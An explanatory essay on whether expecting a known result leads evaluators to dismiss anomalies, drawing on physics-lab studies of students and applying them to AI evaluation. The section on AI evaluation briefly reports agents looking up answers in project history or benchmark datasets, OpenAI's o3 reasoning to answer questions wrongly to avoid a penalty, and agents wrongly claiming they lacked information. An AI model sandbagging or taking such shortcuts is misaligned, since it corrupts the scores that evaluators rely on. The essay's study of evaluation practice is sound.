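# Does expecting a known result make evaluators dismiss surprising outputs? Evidence from physics labs and AI testing

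## What framing is and what counts as investigating a surprise

In education research, framing means a person's working answer to the question "what is going on here?" Physics education researchers use the idea to explain how students treat odd data. Students who think a lab is meant to confirm a textbook result, or who see it as a list of requirements to get through, often do not pursue measurements that contradict the textbook. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) models are in a comparable position, because they usually have some idea of how a model will do on a test, and the model occasionally does something that does not fit. Their framing of the test might likewise predict which oddities they investigate. Findings about students can suggest this hypothesis but cannot confirm it, because evaluators have different training and incentives from first-year students, and some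 evaluators are themselves AI systems.

### Frames in the physics lab

Framing is a concept from linguistics and anthropology. In *What's in a frame?*, the linguist Tannen (1979) called frames and similar mental patterns "structures of expectation" and studied how they affect the way people tell a story. In physics education, Hammer, Elby and colleagues define a frame in *Resources, framing, and transfer* as a set of expectations that affects what a person notices in a situation and how they think to act. Most framing is tacit. Two students in the same lecture may both expect to sit quietly, but one expects to think about what the professor says and the other expects to write it down.

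Expectations therefore act on attention as well as on judgment. *A Theoretical Framework for Physics Education Research* describes them as "a selective filter" on what a student attends to and ignores. For example, *Lessons from pendulums* (Descamps, Tobin and colleagues, 2025) notes that someone who thinks they are following instructions may not think to check whether the instructions make sense, but would check if they saw themselves as taking part in a decision. So a frame could keep an evaluator from noticing an anomaly, meaning a result or output that does not fit what the evaluator expected, and it could also shape what the evaluator does after noticing one.

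Phillips, Sundstrom and colleagues (2021), in *Not engaging with problems in the lab*, used three frames. In a confirmation frame, a person treats a test as a way to show that an already accepted result holds. In a hoops frame (from "jumping through hoops"), the test is a list of requirements to get through, and in an inquiry frame it is a way to find out something not yet known. Sundstrom, Fussell and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing nontraditional physics labs*, recorded seven student groups working with pendulums and found an example of each frame. One group, in a confirmation frame, said of its experiment that "we're supposed to fudge it to say yes". Another, in a hoops frame, spent little time on design and said "Let's just get some numbers down". A third, in an inquiry frame (which the researchers call discovery), was trying "to see if tension makes angle matter", meaning whether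 tension could explain why the angle of release had changed the time of a swing.

*Dynamics of Productive Confirmation Framing in an Introductory Lab* (Descamps, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) cites a large survey in which 66% of students in first-year courses agreed that the primary purpose of physics experiments is to confirm previously known results.

Frames also differ in epistemic agency, which means having and using the authority to decide what the evidence shows. Phillips and colleagues point out that a course can offer students this authority without the students perceiving it or acting on it. One of the pendulum groups used it when the students planned to treat a small statistical value as no effect and a large one as an effect. At another point, the same group gave it up while choosing how to word a conclusion: "let's just say 'may not' then cause we're trying to falsify it right?"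 The instructor had urged the class to try to prove explanations wrong, and the students leaned toward the answer they thought this called for. They had replaced one expected answer with another but had not started to investigate. Telling AI evaluators to look for failures might likewise change which answer they think is expected without leading them to investigate.

Problematizing means turning a vague sense that something is off into a clear question to work on. Two students whom Descamps and colleagues recorded for the 2024 study first noticed "very slight changes" in a pendulum's swing time as the angle of release grew. They soon asked whether letting go too slowly would have a larger effect from a greater height, which is a testable question. They still believed the textbook was right. They had not solved anything yet, but Phillips and colleagues count problematizing as productive even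 when students never solve the problem.

As that episode suggests, the categories overlap, since confirming a model can itself be a hoop to jump through. Frames also shift quickly. In the pendulum class, Sundstrom and colleagues saw six of the seven groups change frame within an activity of about an hour, and two members of one group held different frames at the same time. Other frames are what Hammer and colleagues call "sticky" and survive a direct challenge. A label such as "confirmation frame" therefore describes a stretch of work, and a study that applies it permanently to a person or a company will misclassify some of their work.

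### How an AI evaluation runs

In the simplest AI evaluation, evaluators ask a model a question and compare its reply with the reference answer in an answer key. Many current evaluations test agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, names the parts of these evaluations. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. The agent works on it in an environment, such as a code repository or a simulated airline booking system. The transcript is the full record of what the model wrote and did. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another AI model (often called a judge), scores the transcript or the state in which the agent left the environment. These can differ, as when a transcript ends with the message that a flight is booked but the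 database holds no reservation.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write that benchmark scores, or results on standard sets of tasks, influence decisions about release, funding and deployment. They argue that a pass or fail result alone is too little evidence for the conclusions people draw from it.

Some anomalies are visible in the score. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task. Other anomalies appear only in the transcript, even though the score looks ordinary. Kirgis and colleagues collected such cases from several testing organisations. Coding agents had looked up a later version of the code in the project's history, and web agents had gone to the benchmark's own dataset online. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that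 it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. A failing score can also mislead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

The UK government's AI Security Institute counted odd behaviour across its transcripts. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said in effect that they had not been given enough information to solve the task. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one in every turn. Someone who looked only at the scores could easily have attributed the failures to a lack of ability.

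An anomaly can also be just an impression. Anthropic describes teams whose users report that an agent "feels worse" after a change, when the team has no measurements to check the complaint against. A tester can have the same feeling. This kind of anomaly is probably the easiest to dismiss, because the tester has nothing to point to, and problematizing it would mean finding something to count or compare.

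### Four fates of an anomaly

In AI testing, a surprising output may go unseen simply because nobody opened the transcript. Some agents run for thousands of steps, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats reading every transcript as impractical for large datasets. The guide recommends sampling, for example from both passes and failures, and keeping notes on surprising behaviour. Leaving a transcript unopened is a different problem from reading it and missing the odd part, though in both cases the surprise goes unrecorded. Framing could contribute to either, because an evaluator who expected a pass rate of 80% and got 80% has little reason to open the transcripts or read them closely.

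An evaluator may also see the anomaly and explain it away, which means attributing it to a harmless cause without testing that cause, even if it is the right one. Smith, Stein and Holmes (2018), in *Surprise! Shifting students away from model-verifying frames in physics labs*, recorded a student who blamed "human error" after her group found a measurable difference between two swing times that should be equal according to the textbook formula. In AI testing, an evaluator who blames the set-up will often be correct, because errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some of the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed.

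People can also adjust the data or the analysis until the anomaly disappears. Two other students in the study by Smith and colleagues saw the difference in swing times stand out more clearly as their measurements improved, then went back to timing single swings, a less precise method that would blur the difference. An AI evaluator could do something similar by dropping an awkward task or loosening the grading rules. But some changes are proper repairs. A scoring bug in one benchmark had led evaluators to underestimate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and removing such a bug makes the test better. The sign of a proper repair is that someone established the fault first, on evidence that would have held whether the score then rose or fell.

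The remaining possibility is that evaluators investigate the surprise. Investigation here means any follow-up check that could show whether the anomaly is an error or a real finding, even if the check finds only a boring error or leaves the question open. Examples include going back through a transcript to see where an agent got its answer and rerunning the task with the suspected shortcut closed off. Kirgis and colleagues did this kind of work on the airline tasks of τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents that measures reliability by whether an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts. They found from the logs that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered that measure by nearly 50%.

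Any count of these outcomes will overrepresent investigations, because investigations tend to leave notes and adjustments only sometimes do. An anomaly that nobody noticed leaves no record, and is counted only if somebody finds it later.

### What "predicts" means

If framing predicts follow-up, then knowing the frame improves one's guess about whether anyone will investigate an anomaly. That is a weaker claim than saying the frame causes the follow-up. In an invented example, evaluators investigate 10 of 40 anomalies in confirmatory tests (25%) and 22 of 40 in exploratory tests (55%), so framing looks important. But deadlines could explain the difference, which can be checked by splitting the same 80 anomalies by whether the evaluators were working under one.

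| Anomalies investigated (invented figures) | Confirmatory tests | Exploratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Under a deadline | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| No deadline | 7 of 10 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| All | 10 of 40 (25%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

The gap disappears after accounting for deadlines. Evaluators in a hurry investigated one anomaly in ten regardless of frame, and confirmatory tests were more often rushed. Framing still predicts follow-up across the whole set, so a manager could use it to guess where anomalies are going uninvestigated. But moving the deadlines would affect follow-up a good deal, whereas persuading these evaluators to see their tests as exploratory would have no effect.

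Time pressure is a rival explanation in the student labs too. Phillips and colleagues observed one group that started discussing its odd data with 12 minutes left, and they remark that a hoops framing made sense at that point. *Confirming what we know* (2018) found that the intent to confirm a model went together with questionable research practices that students had recorded in their own lab notes. The researchers suspected that this intent caused most of the practices, but said that they had observed only a correlation.

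Even with perfect information about deadlines, there would be another difficulty, because researchers infer frames from what people say and do. Sundstrom and colleagues, for instance, list manipulating data among the behaviours that go with a low-agency frame, and responding to data with questions among those that go with more agency. If a researcher assigns the frame after seeing how a group handled its anomaly, the frame will match the handling largely because it was inferred from it. A fair test needs evidence of the framing from before the anomaly appeared, such as a written test plan or the evaluators' instructions.

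## The beach ball lab: seven student groups and data that fit neither model

Phillips and colleagues applied their three frames to a single lab session at Cornell University. They recorded 19 students, in seven groups of two or three, who threw balls into the air and compared the motion with two models. The course designers had chosen the task so that neither model would fit a beach ball, so every group was likely to run into an anomaly. Four groups problematized it and three did not. The researchers compared the groups' working habits, contact with the instructor and framing, and concluded that the main difference between the four groups and the other three was framing.

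The students had unusually good conditions for investigating. Mostly first- and second-year engineers, they designed their own experiments, and their marks depended on whether their data justified their findings. In the previous unit they had found that a pendulum's swing time depends on the angle of release, which most of them had not expected. This session opened with discussions of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs, and how to reduce it. The lab manual hinted that "there may be an even better model!" than the two on offer. The instructor was an experienced teaching assistant who knew physics education research and agreed with the lab's aims.

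### Why neither model fits

In the first model, gravity is the only force on the ball, so the ball accelerates downward at 9.8 metres per second squared (m/s²) for the whole flight. The second model adds drag, or air resistance, which acts against the ball's motion. Drag pulls the ball down as it rises, so it slows at more than 9.8 m/s², and pushes it up as it falls, so it speeds up at less than 9.8 m/s².

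Both models leave out buoyancy, the upward push of the surrounding air. Buoyancy acts upward whether the ball is rising or falling, so it lowers the acceleration in both cases. The students had discussed drag in lectures but not yet buoyancy.

How much buoyancy matters depends on the ball's mass compared with the mass of the air it displaces. As an illustration, take a beach ball with a radius of 0.15 m and a mass of 60 g, including the air inside. Its volume is (4/3)πr³, or about 0.014 m³. Air has a density of about 1.2 kg/m³, so the ball displaces about 17 g of it, and the buoyant force equals the weight of those 17 g. The net downward force is then the weight of only 43 g, but it still has to accelerate 60 g:

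9.8 × (60 − 17) / 60 ≈ 7.0 m/s²

This ignores the nearby air that speeds up and slows down with the ball. Including it would lower the figure further, to a little over 6 m/s². Drag matters much less than buoyancy in a gentle throw. At 1 m/s, drag would change this ball's acceleration by about 0.3 m/s², compared with 2.8 m/s² for buoyancy. A basketball has a mass of around 620 g and displaces only about 9 g of air, so its acceleration should be about 9.7 m/s², which is hard to distinguish from the textbook value.

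| Beach ball's downward acceleration (m/s²) | Going up | Coming down |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity only | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Gravity and drag | More than 9.8 | Less than 9.8 |
| Gravity and buoyancy (illustrative ball) | About 7.0 | About 7.0 |
| Measured by one of the groups | About 6.5 | About 6.5 |

The drag model also predicts an acceleration below 9.8 m/s² on the way down, so a low value there does not rule out drag. Students can see that drag cannot be the explanation only if they look at the upward half of the flight separately or notice that the acceleration hardly changes. If they fit a single line to the whole flight, they get one low number, which looks like what drag would produce. Two of the three groups that did not problematize the conflict analysed their beach ball data this way.

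By the end of the session, all seven groups had collected and partly analysed data in which the beach ball's acceleration was clearly below 9.8 m/s² and the basketball's was close to it. Two of the groups didn't get the anomalous beach ball data until late in the session.

### What the four engaged groups did

Sundstrom, Phillips and Holmes (2020), in *Problematizing in inquiry-based labs*, had already studied the four groups that took up the problem. After recognizing the inconsistency, these groups commonly discussed the physics explicitly, proposed a new experiment or calculation, and checked their earlier calculations. The order and length of these activities varied widely between groups.

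The 2021 paper analyses in detail the framing of one of these four groups, Group C. Its two members, Cora and Jack (all the names are pseudonyms), measured about 6.5 m/s² in both directions and rechecked which data points they had used. Cora then suggested that they could "just report" what they had predicted and what they had found. The group may have been in a hoops frame, because Cora was concentrating on the notes. But after a 14-second silence she asked whether drag might also point up while the ball was rising. Jack agreed, then changed his mind, saying, "No, that doesn't make sense." He asked what else could be going on and started throwing the ball in the air while Cora watched. They later read about possible explanations online, and their lab notes end with the remark that one of them could easily have kept typing for another half hour.

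Among the other groups, Group A joked that the moon caused the extra upward force. Members of Group B repeated trials until they were satisfied with their data, and often asked one another what the data meant. In Group D, one student proposed buoyancy almost as soon as the group acknowledged the problem. The group abandoned the idea almost immediately and later dropped an empty soda bottle, a roll of tape and a coffee filter to test whether an object's shape affects its acceleration. Group D still counted as engaged because problematizing does not require a solution.

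### Time on task and help from the instructor

In the first phase of the analysis, the researchers timed how long each group spent talking on topic, talking off topic, sitting in silence, and collecting data. A second person coded a 10-minute sample and largely agreed with the original coding. In the six groups with clear enough audio, the great majority of the talk was on topic. Three of the engaged groups spent 3% or less of their talk off topic, and Group A spent 8%, mostly while clearing up. The two audible groups that did not engage, F and G, spent the most time off topic, and only they had off-topic conversations longer than a minute in the middle of the lab.

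Group E's two members spent over half the session in silence, usually on opposite sides of the table, and wrote the shortest notes in the class.

The groups also got their data at different times. Group E didn't have any usable data until about 80 minutes into the two-hour session. Group G's first attempt with the beach ball failed, and it had no usable beach ball data until about 75 minutes in. Group F had its data early but collected the least. The instructor told groups when they had enough data to start their analysis. Group F followed his suggestion, but most groups kept measuring anyway, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of epistemic agency.

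Phillips and colleagues describe the differences from this phase and the next as minor. That is reasonable for time on task, at least in the groups they could hear. It is harder to accept for the timing of the data, because a group that first sees an anomaly with 45 minutes left has much less chance to investigate it.

The second phase covered every conversation between a group and the instructor, who wore a microphone. The engaged groups did not consistently have more or less contact with him than the others. The groups that spoke to him most often were C, which engaged, and G, which did not. He spent the least time helping Group D interpret its results, at 15 seconds, and its members had thought of buoyancy and gone on to test other objects. He spent the most time, 650 seconds, helping Group F, so lack of help cannot explain why that group did not engage. He may have spent so long with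 Group F because he saw that it was struggling.

### Group F: "close enough"

For the third phase, the researchers transcribed the moments when students compared their beach ball data with the models, and looked for signs of framing in what the students said and did. Group F puzzled them most at first. Its members, Michelle, Ariel and Kyle, had clear data early and worked almost constantly, but they never seriously discussed why their data fit neither model. Kyle hardly spoke, so the group's framing is in practice Michelle and Ariel's.

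Michelle's group got 6.94 m/s² in their first trial. They discarded it without discussing why and took more measurements, one of which gave 6.792 m/s² when they fitted a single line to the whole flight. Michelle reasoned that drag should bring the value below 8, and that theirs was "close enough to 7 that it should be fine, right?" She had no calculation to support either the 8 or the 7. The drag model predicts an acceleration above 9.8 m/s² for half of the flight, but she could not see the conflict because the single line gave one value for both halves.

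The instructor suggested checking whether the models' predictions held throughout the flight, and the students turned to what to write in their report. When he came back, Michelle told him the result was close enough to assume some drag. He told her to "get in the falsification mindset" and consider what the data ruled out. In a later conversation, he asked about the shape of their velocity graph. It was a straight line, which means constant acceleration. Ariel said, "Oh but we expect it to not be constant." Michelle noticed a second problem, that a constant acceleration should be closer to 9.8. The instructor told them they had found "the right weird thing", which not every group had managed yet, and asked them to draw a diagram of the forces that would explain it.

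They did not draw the diagram. Seconds after he left, Ariel summed up the result as "constant but not the right value" and wrote it down. Later a student from another group asked what they had found, and she correctly replied that the acceleration was constant but less than 9.8, "so that it rules out both models". But once the visitor had gone, Michelle asked "what do we do to like make it closer to 9.8?"

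Group F had therefore noticed the anomaly and briefly described it accurately. Unlike some students in pendulum labs, its members did not alter their figure of 6.79. With 35 minutes left, they moved on to the "revised experiment" that the lab manual required and repeated their measurements with a basketball. The first result, 9.607 m/s², delighted them. When another came out at 10.29, Michelle called it "a little high".

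At this stage they did discuss possible causes, including rotation and air pressure. The air pressure idea was closer to the truth than they realized, because buoyancy comes from air pressure being slightly higher beneath an object than above it. They tested the idea by dropping the basketball from two heights and found no measurable difference. But buoyancy hardly changes over a metre or two, and on a basketball it is tiny anyway, so they would have got the same result whether or not buoyancy was slowing the beach ball. They concluded that the pressure force was negligible and that gravity alone was "probably the best…estimation".

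It is debatable whether Group F's experiment counts as an investigation. The group named a possible cause and ran an experiment on it, as Group D did with shape. Phillips and colleagues count only Group D's work as an investigation, because Group F never connected its ideas to the beach ball data and seemed mainly to want a justification to put in its notes. The transcript supports that reading. Ariel, for example, asked the others whether they preferred one of the explanations, as if preference would settle it. The instructor took a kinder view, calling the group's struggle "productive" as it packed up and saying that he had deliberately held back further guidance.

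### Groups E and G

The researchers could hear Group E clearly discuss its results only once, and that conversation was about the basketball. Paulo asked whether they could "just test the beach ball" next, which the researchers take as evidence of a hoops frame. Katie told the instructor she knew air drag was acting on the ball. When he asked whether she really knew, she said "Oh, I assumed." The group planned the beach ball trial to look for the drag that the basketball had not shown. They got a low acceleration, did not separate the rise from the fall, and wrote that the result supported the drag model. A whole-class discussion had refuted this claim before the group took the measurement. Group E explained the anomaly away, but the recording does not show whether Katie and Paulo ever saw it as an anomaly.

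Group G did see a conflict. In the last 12 minutes its members agreed that the gravity model held for the basketball and failed for the beach ball. Mike added, "We can't say it's air drag", and Rachel typed that something else might be responsible for the difference, which was close to a question they could work on. But they did not discuss what else it might be, and soon they were considering how few points they would lose for an incomplete answer, since the instructor had taken off only a quarter of a point for a similar gap the last time. Brett gave the instructor their "final answer", that each ball ruled out one of the models. The instructor replied that the difference was interesting and that they would look into it more in the next session. The lab unit ran over two sessions and the study covers only the first, so Group G may have investigated its anomaly a week later.

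### Does framing explain the difference?

Group F is the researchers' best evidence. Its members had the data early, stayed on task for most of the session, and got more help with interpretation than any other group. The instructor also told them directly that their odd result was the point of the exercise. A lack of time, effort or help therefore does not explain what they did, but a persistent confirmation frame would. Descamps and colleagues (2024) summarize the finding as students in a confirmation frame failing "to notice and attend to" discrepancies, but Group F did notice the discrepancy and failed only to attend to it.

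The main weakness is that the researchers inferred the framing from the same talk that showed the outcome. When Michelle asked how to get closer to 9.8, they took her question as evidence of a confirmation frame, but it is also an example of the failure that the frame is supposed to explain. Likewise, they took Jack's "that doesn't make sense" as evidence of an inquiry frame in Group C, but it is also the start of problematizing. Phillips and colleagues describe an inquiry framing as "necessary for problematizing". If that is true by definition, no group could have engaged without one. Before they analysed the framing of the other three groups, the researchers also knew from the 2020 study which groups had engaged. They report how well coders agreed in the first two phases but not on framing.

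The transcripts allow a rough check of whether students' first comments on their beach ball results predict what they do next. Michelle's "close enough" suggested that Group F would not investigate, and it did not. Cora's suggestion that they "just report" the mismatch pointed to the same outcome for Group C, but within a minute or so she and Jack were investigating. The researchers describe Group C's pattern, in which students shift between frames but spend more time on inquiry, as typical of the engaged groups. If so, an early reading of the frame may often be wrong. It would be more useful to know whether the frame will change, but nobody can know that in advance.

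Seven groups is also a very small sample. Suppose someone had judged every group's framing independently and found inquiry frames in exactly the four that engaged. If framing had nothing to do with engagement, a match this perfect would happen by chance one time in 35, which would be respectable evidence. But Group E's framing is mostly unknown, because little of its talk is audible. Without Group E, the chance of a perfect match rises to one in 15. Group G got its data so late that time pressure could explain both its hoops frame and its failure to engage, and with Group G also excluded, the chance is one in five. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because nobody judged the frames independently.

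Another rival explanation, besides time pressure, is that the students did not know what to do next, and for Group F this is the most plausible one. Neither they nor the engaged groups had studied buoyancy, but some students will have been better than others at inventing a test. The researchers suggest that Group F might have had a more productive discussion if the instructor had spent less time challenging its framing and given more direct instructions. They also describe the group as entering a hoops frame when its data fitted neither model and it could not see how to follow them up. On that account, the frame was partly a result of being stuck.

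Social dynamics may also have played a part. The instructor had asked students to work with people they had not worked with before, so no group had an established way of working. In Group G, Brett was often away from the table, and when he was there he and Mike talked about alcohol and spring break. Rachel, who kept asking them to return to the task, said she felt as if she were in a fraternity. The researchers think these dynamics may have limited what the group achieved, but they cannot separate this effect from those of the late data or the framing.

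The instructor wanted Group F to think for themselves, but his wording may have discouraged it. Sundstrom, Fussell and colleagues (2022), in *Students' varying responses to instructor prompts for frame shifts in physics labs*, argue that prompts should tell students explicitly that the outcome is unknown and that they are producing the knowledge. The instructor said that telling Group F what to do would ruin the exercise, and congratulated them on finding the right weird thing. Students could reasonably conclude that he already had the answer and that it made sense to keep asking him for it. If Group F concluded this, their framing was partly accurate, since the designers had planned the result.

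The confirmation bias exercise did not protect Group F either. It is impossible to tell whether it helped anyone, because all seven groups did it and there was no comparison class without it.

### What the study can say about prediction

The study offers a plausible explanation for why one well-supported group did not investigate an anomaly it had seen. It cannot show how often this happens, as Phillips and colleagues acknowledge, because they observed one section at a selective university with an unusually experienced instructor. They expect that four in seven is an optimistic estimate of the share of groups that engage. They conclude only that groups that take on a confirmation or hoops frame while discussing their data "may not problematize".

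It also cannot show that framing predicts follow-up. To test this, researchers would have to ask each student at the start what the lab was for and what they expected to find. Coders who did not know the outcomes would classify those answers, and other coders would judge from the later recordings whether each group had investigated. The researchers would also need many more groups, and a record of when each one first had usable data, so that they could compare groups with the same amount of time left. They should expect some groups to break the pattern, because in other labs a confirmation frame has helped students investigate.

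## The pendulum labs: students who changed or reinterpreted their data

Some students in pendulum labs changed the experiment or the analysis to bring the result closer to the textbook, whereas students in the beach ball lab mostly left their measurements alone even when they could not explain them. Researchers have also studied far more people than in the beach ball lab, reading the lab notes of over a hundred groups and surveying thousands of students about what experiments are for.

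### Why a wide swing takes longer

The period of a pendulum is the time it takes to swing away and back once. For a pendulum of length L, the textbook formula is

T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The angle of release does not appear, so the formula predicts that a wide swing takes exactly as long as a narrow one.

That is nearly true. Gravity pulls the pendulum back towards the middle with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical. The textbook derivation replaces sin θ with θ itself, in radians, which makes the mathematics much easier. The two are almost equal at small angles, but θ grows faster. At 20°, θ is 0.349 and sin θ is 0.342, so the real pull is about 2% weaker than the formula assumes, and the pendulum comes back a little late. For a release angle θ, a good approximation is

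T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16)

For a pendulum about a metre long, T₀ is 2 seconds. The period is 2.0038 s when the pendulum is released from 10° (0.175 radians) and 2.0152 s when it is released from 20°, a difference of about 0.011 s.

Nobody can time a single swing that well by hand. If a student's timings vary by about 0.1 s, the error is nine times the difference they are looking for. But the error comes from starting and stopping the watch, so it stays the same however many swings they count. Timing 20 swings and dividing by 20 cuts it to 0.005 s per swing, and averaging repeated trials cuts it further. Descamps and colleagues (2025) note that mechanical stopwatches are good enough.

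To decide whether two periods differ, students in these labs calculate a statistic called t′ (t-prime), which is similar to the standard t-test. It divides the difference between the two average periods by their combined uncertainty:

t′ = |T₁ − T₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the uncertainties of the averages, each equal to the standard deviation of the trials divided by the square root of the number of trials. Under the guidelines given to students, a t′ below 1 means the periods are indistinguishable, a t′ above 3 means they are distinguishable, and anything in between is inconclusive.

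With ten trials at each angle and the timing error above, single swings would give a t′ of about 0.3, and sets of 20 swings would give about 5, ignoring the slight loss of amplitude over 20 swings. So a low t′ can mean that the periods are the same or just that the timing was rough. If students follow the instruction to improve their measurements, t′ will tend to rise, but students who want the periods to match can get a low t′ by measuring badly.

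### What 107 groups wrote in their notes

*Confirming what we know* (Stein, Smith and Holmes) draws on notes from this experiment by 107 groups at two research universities and a community college. The experiment was the first lab in a course meant to teach experimentation rather than to verify formulas. The instructions gave students the textbook formula without teaching the approximation behind it, though some students knew about the approximation. Students were to treat the notebook as a journal of what they did and why. Forty groups (37%) measured well enough to distinguish the two periods.

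About 30% of the groups (roughly 32) recorded at least one questionable research practice. Sundstrom and colleagues quote the same three researchers, who later defined these practices as "decisions or behaviors that call into question the objectivity of experimental results". The practices fell into four categories, and a group could appear in more than one.

| Category | Example from the notes | Groups |
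|---|---|---|
| Unjustified interpretation | A high t′ "means our experiment was not very accurate" | 21 (20%) |
| Subjective interpretation | The mismatch with the formula is a "concern" | 13 (12%) |
| Aim to prove or disprove the formula | The group wants to make the two periods more similar | 9 (8%) |
| Data manipulation | A follow-up experiment deliberately increases the uncertainty | 3 (3%) |

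In most of the unjustified interpretations, groups explained the anomaly away as a systematic error, meaning one that pushes every measurement the same way, with no evidence except the value of t′. One group wrote that if it could reduce its error, t′ "should have been much lower". But reducing random timing error raises t′ when the periods really differ.

Outright manipulation was rare, but one group decided to make its standard errors ten times larger because it "liked the low" values of t′ that resulted. Multiplying both uncertainties by ten divides t′ by ten, so a clear difference with a t′ of 5 would become an apparent match at 0.5.

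The 30% figure therefore covers conduct of very different seriousness, and some of it seems harmless. A group could be counted for calling its result "good". Another was counted for doubting the statistical test because a large standard error had lowered t′, which is a reasonable concern.

Of the groups with questionable practices, 70% (about 22) recorded only practices that served to confirm the formula. Another 20% (about six) recorded some practices that served to confirm it and others that worked against it or had no clear aim. Three groups wanted to disprove the formula, which the researchers did not count as confirmation.

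The researchers also compared each group's conclusion with its own final t′. They scored a group −2 if it accepted the formula despite a t′ above 3, +2 if it rejected the formula despite a t′ below 1, and 0 if it followed its data, with −1 and +1 for the cases in between. Groups with confirmatory practices got similar t′ values to groups with no questionable practices. But they were less likely to reject the formula when their data contradicted it, and less likely to question it when their data agreed with it. Chance alone would produce a tendency this strong about one time in 45.

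This result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the scores measure which way a group leaned, not how closely it followed its data. A group that questions the formula when its t′ is below 1 is also departing from its evidence, and groups with none of the practices on record did this more often. Second, the researchers identified both the practices and the conclusions from the same notes. A group that writes "our high t′ must be an error" has more or less said that it will accept the formula.

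### Ali and Ben

Video shows more clearly how students make such decisions. For their 2018 case study, Smith and colleagues filmed six groups and closely analysed one pair, whom they called Ali and Ben. These were the students who went back to timing single swings after better measurements had made the anomaly clearer. While setting up before the session, they agreed that the purpose was "to prove that the period is not affected by the angle". They looked for a procedure in the handout, found none, and decided that this was a good approach.

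As they added trials, t′ rose into the inconclusive range, and they told the instructor that it was getting "worse". The instructor pointed to the formula and asked whether anything might make the periods distinguishable. They said they were worried about their data collection. He suggested trying another angle or talking to a group with different results, but Ben consulted a student whose results were also inconclusive. At one point Ali asked what they were supposed to find, and Ben replied that the lab was "just to see how we do labs".

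For their last round, they examined the formula for t′ to see what would make it smaller. They returned to single swings and also lengthened the string to see whether that would "help or hurt" their data. By their own standard, a longer string should have hurt, because the gap between the two periods grows in proportion to T₀, making the effect easier to detect. Single swings, however, could hide the effect. They wrote these decisions in their notes, which suggests they saw nothing wrong with them.

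Ali and Ben stated their frame before they had any anomalous data, so nobody had to infer it from how they handled the anomaly. Someone who knew their frame could have predicted fairly well what they did. But the researchers selected them because they had been so explicit about it. Three of the other five groups also seemed to begin by trying to verify the formula, and the paper does not report whether they too lowered their precision. Without that information, we can't estimate how often a confirmation frame leads to manipulation, although this case shows how it can.

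In interviews six months later, Ben recalled thinking that the equation did not contain the angle, so the data "just has some source of error in it, and we're fine". Ali said they had been "trying to prove the opposite" of what their most precise data showed. These accounts fit the video, but by the time of the interviews both students had received months of teaching about what they should have done.

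### The 2020 study

In *How expectations of confirmation influence students' experimentation decisions in introductory labs*, Smith, Stein and Holmes (2020) surveyed students entering introductory physics, using open-ended questions about the purpose of labs. They also interviewed students about their earlier labs and analysed video of individual groups.

The students overwhelmingly said that labs were for confirming or supplementing what they learned in lectures. Almost all their earlier labs, at school and in other college subjects, had also been confirmatory, with or without step-by-step instructions. The researchers therefore suggest that the goal of confirming does more harm than rigid instructions. The interviews partly support this, since students had formed this view of labs even from loosely structured ones. But if almost all earlier labs were confirmatory, the researchers had few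 students with experience of other kinds of lab for comparison.

In the videos, students used questionable practices even though their instructors had told them that confirmation was not the aim. Descamps and colleagues (2024) summarize that these students noticed conflicts between their data and the formula, but often responded by disregarding or manipulating the data. They put "getting correct answers" ahead of staying true to their evidence, and some played down or rejected the idea that their experiment could produce knowledge at all.

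Smith and colleagues wrote that their data did not allow them to claim that confirmatory expectations necessarily lead to questionable practices. Failing to get the expected result might instead suggest a mistake and "productively send the student into a troubleshooting mode". A student who is sure that the formula is right has a good reason to look for a fault in the apparatus, and an honest search can find a real one.

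### How many students expect to confirm

In the largest survey, *Students' views about the nature of experimental physics* (Wilcox and Lewandowski, 2017), 7,167 students at 75 institutions, mostly in the United States, responded to 30 statements about experiments. Descamps and colleagues cite this survey when they report that 66% of first-year students agreed that experiments are mainly for confirming known results, but Wilcox and Lewandowski say only that more than 50% agreed. The 66% may include some students who chose "neutral", because the scoring separates students who gave the expert answer, "disagree", from everyone else.

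This belief also stands out in smaller surveys. *What's happening in traditional and inquiry-based introductory labs?* (2019) found that students at one large university gave mostly expert-like answers to a group of statements about experiments, except the one about confirming known results. *Investigating students' views of experimental physics in German laboratory classes* (2022) found that students' least expert-like views were about the same aspects of experimental physics in each country it compared, so the general pattern is probably not limited to American teaching.

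Students who agree with the statement do not necessarily want to force the data to fit. Wilcox and Lewandowski suggest that students may count anything a theory predicts as a "known result", so that testing a prediction would count as confirming one. Fewer than half of the first-year students thought that an experimental physicist would disagree with the statement. *Correlating students' views about experimental physics with their sense of project ownership* (2018) describes an analysis of over 200 written responses in which a common argument was that confirming a known result still adds to the student's own knowledge. Students may also be describing their courses accurately, since the instructors of roughly 80% of the courses in the large survey named reinforcing physics concepts as a main goal.

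Hu and Zwickl, in *Examining students' personal epistemology*, asked a more open-ended question: why are experiments a common part of physics classes? In the introductory courses, 91% of the 75 algebra-based students and all 28 calculus-based students said that experiments supplement the learning of concepts. So did 55% of the 31 doctoral students, but 74% of the doctoral students also said that physics rests on experiments, compared with 4% of the algebra-based students and 7% of the calculus-based students. Students can want an experiment to help them picture a theory without wanting to prove it right, so the percentages who said experiments supplement learning probably overstate how many would start a lab aiming to confirm a theory.

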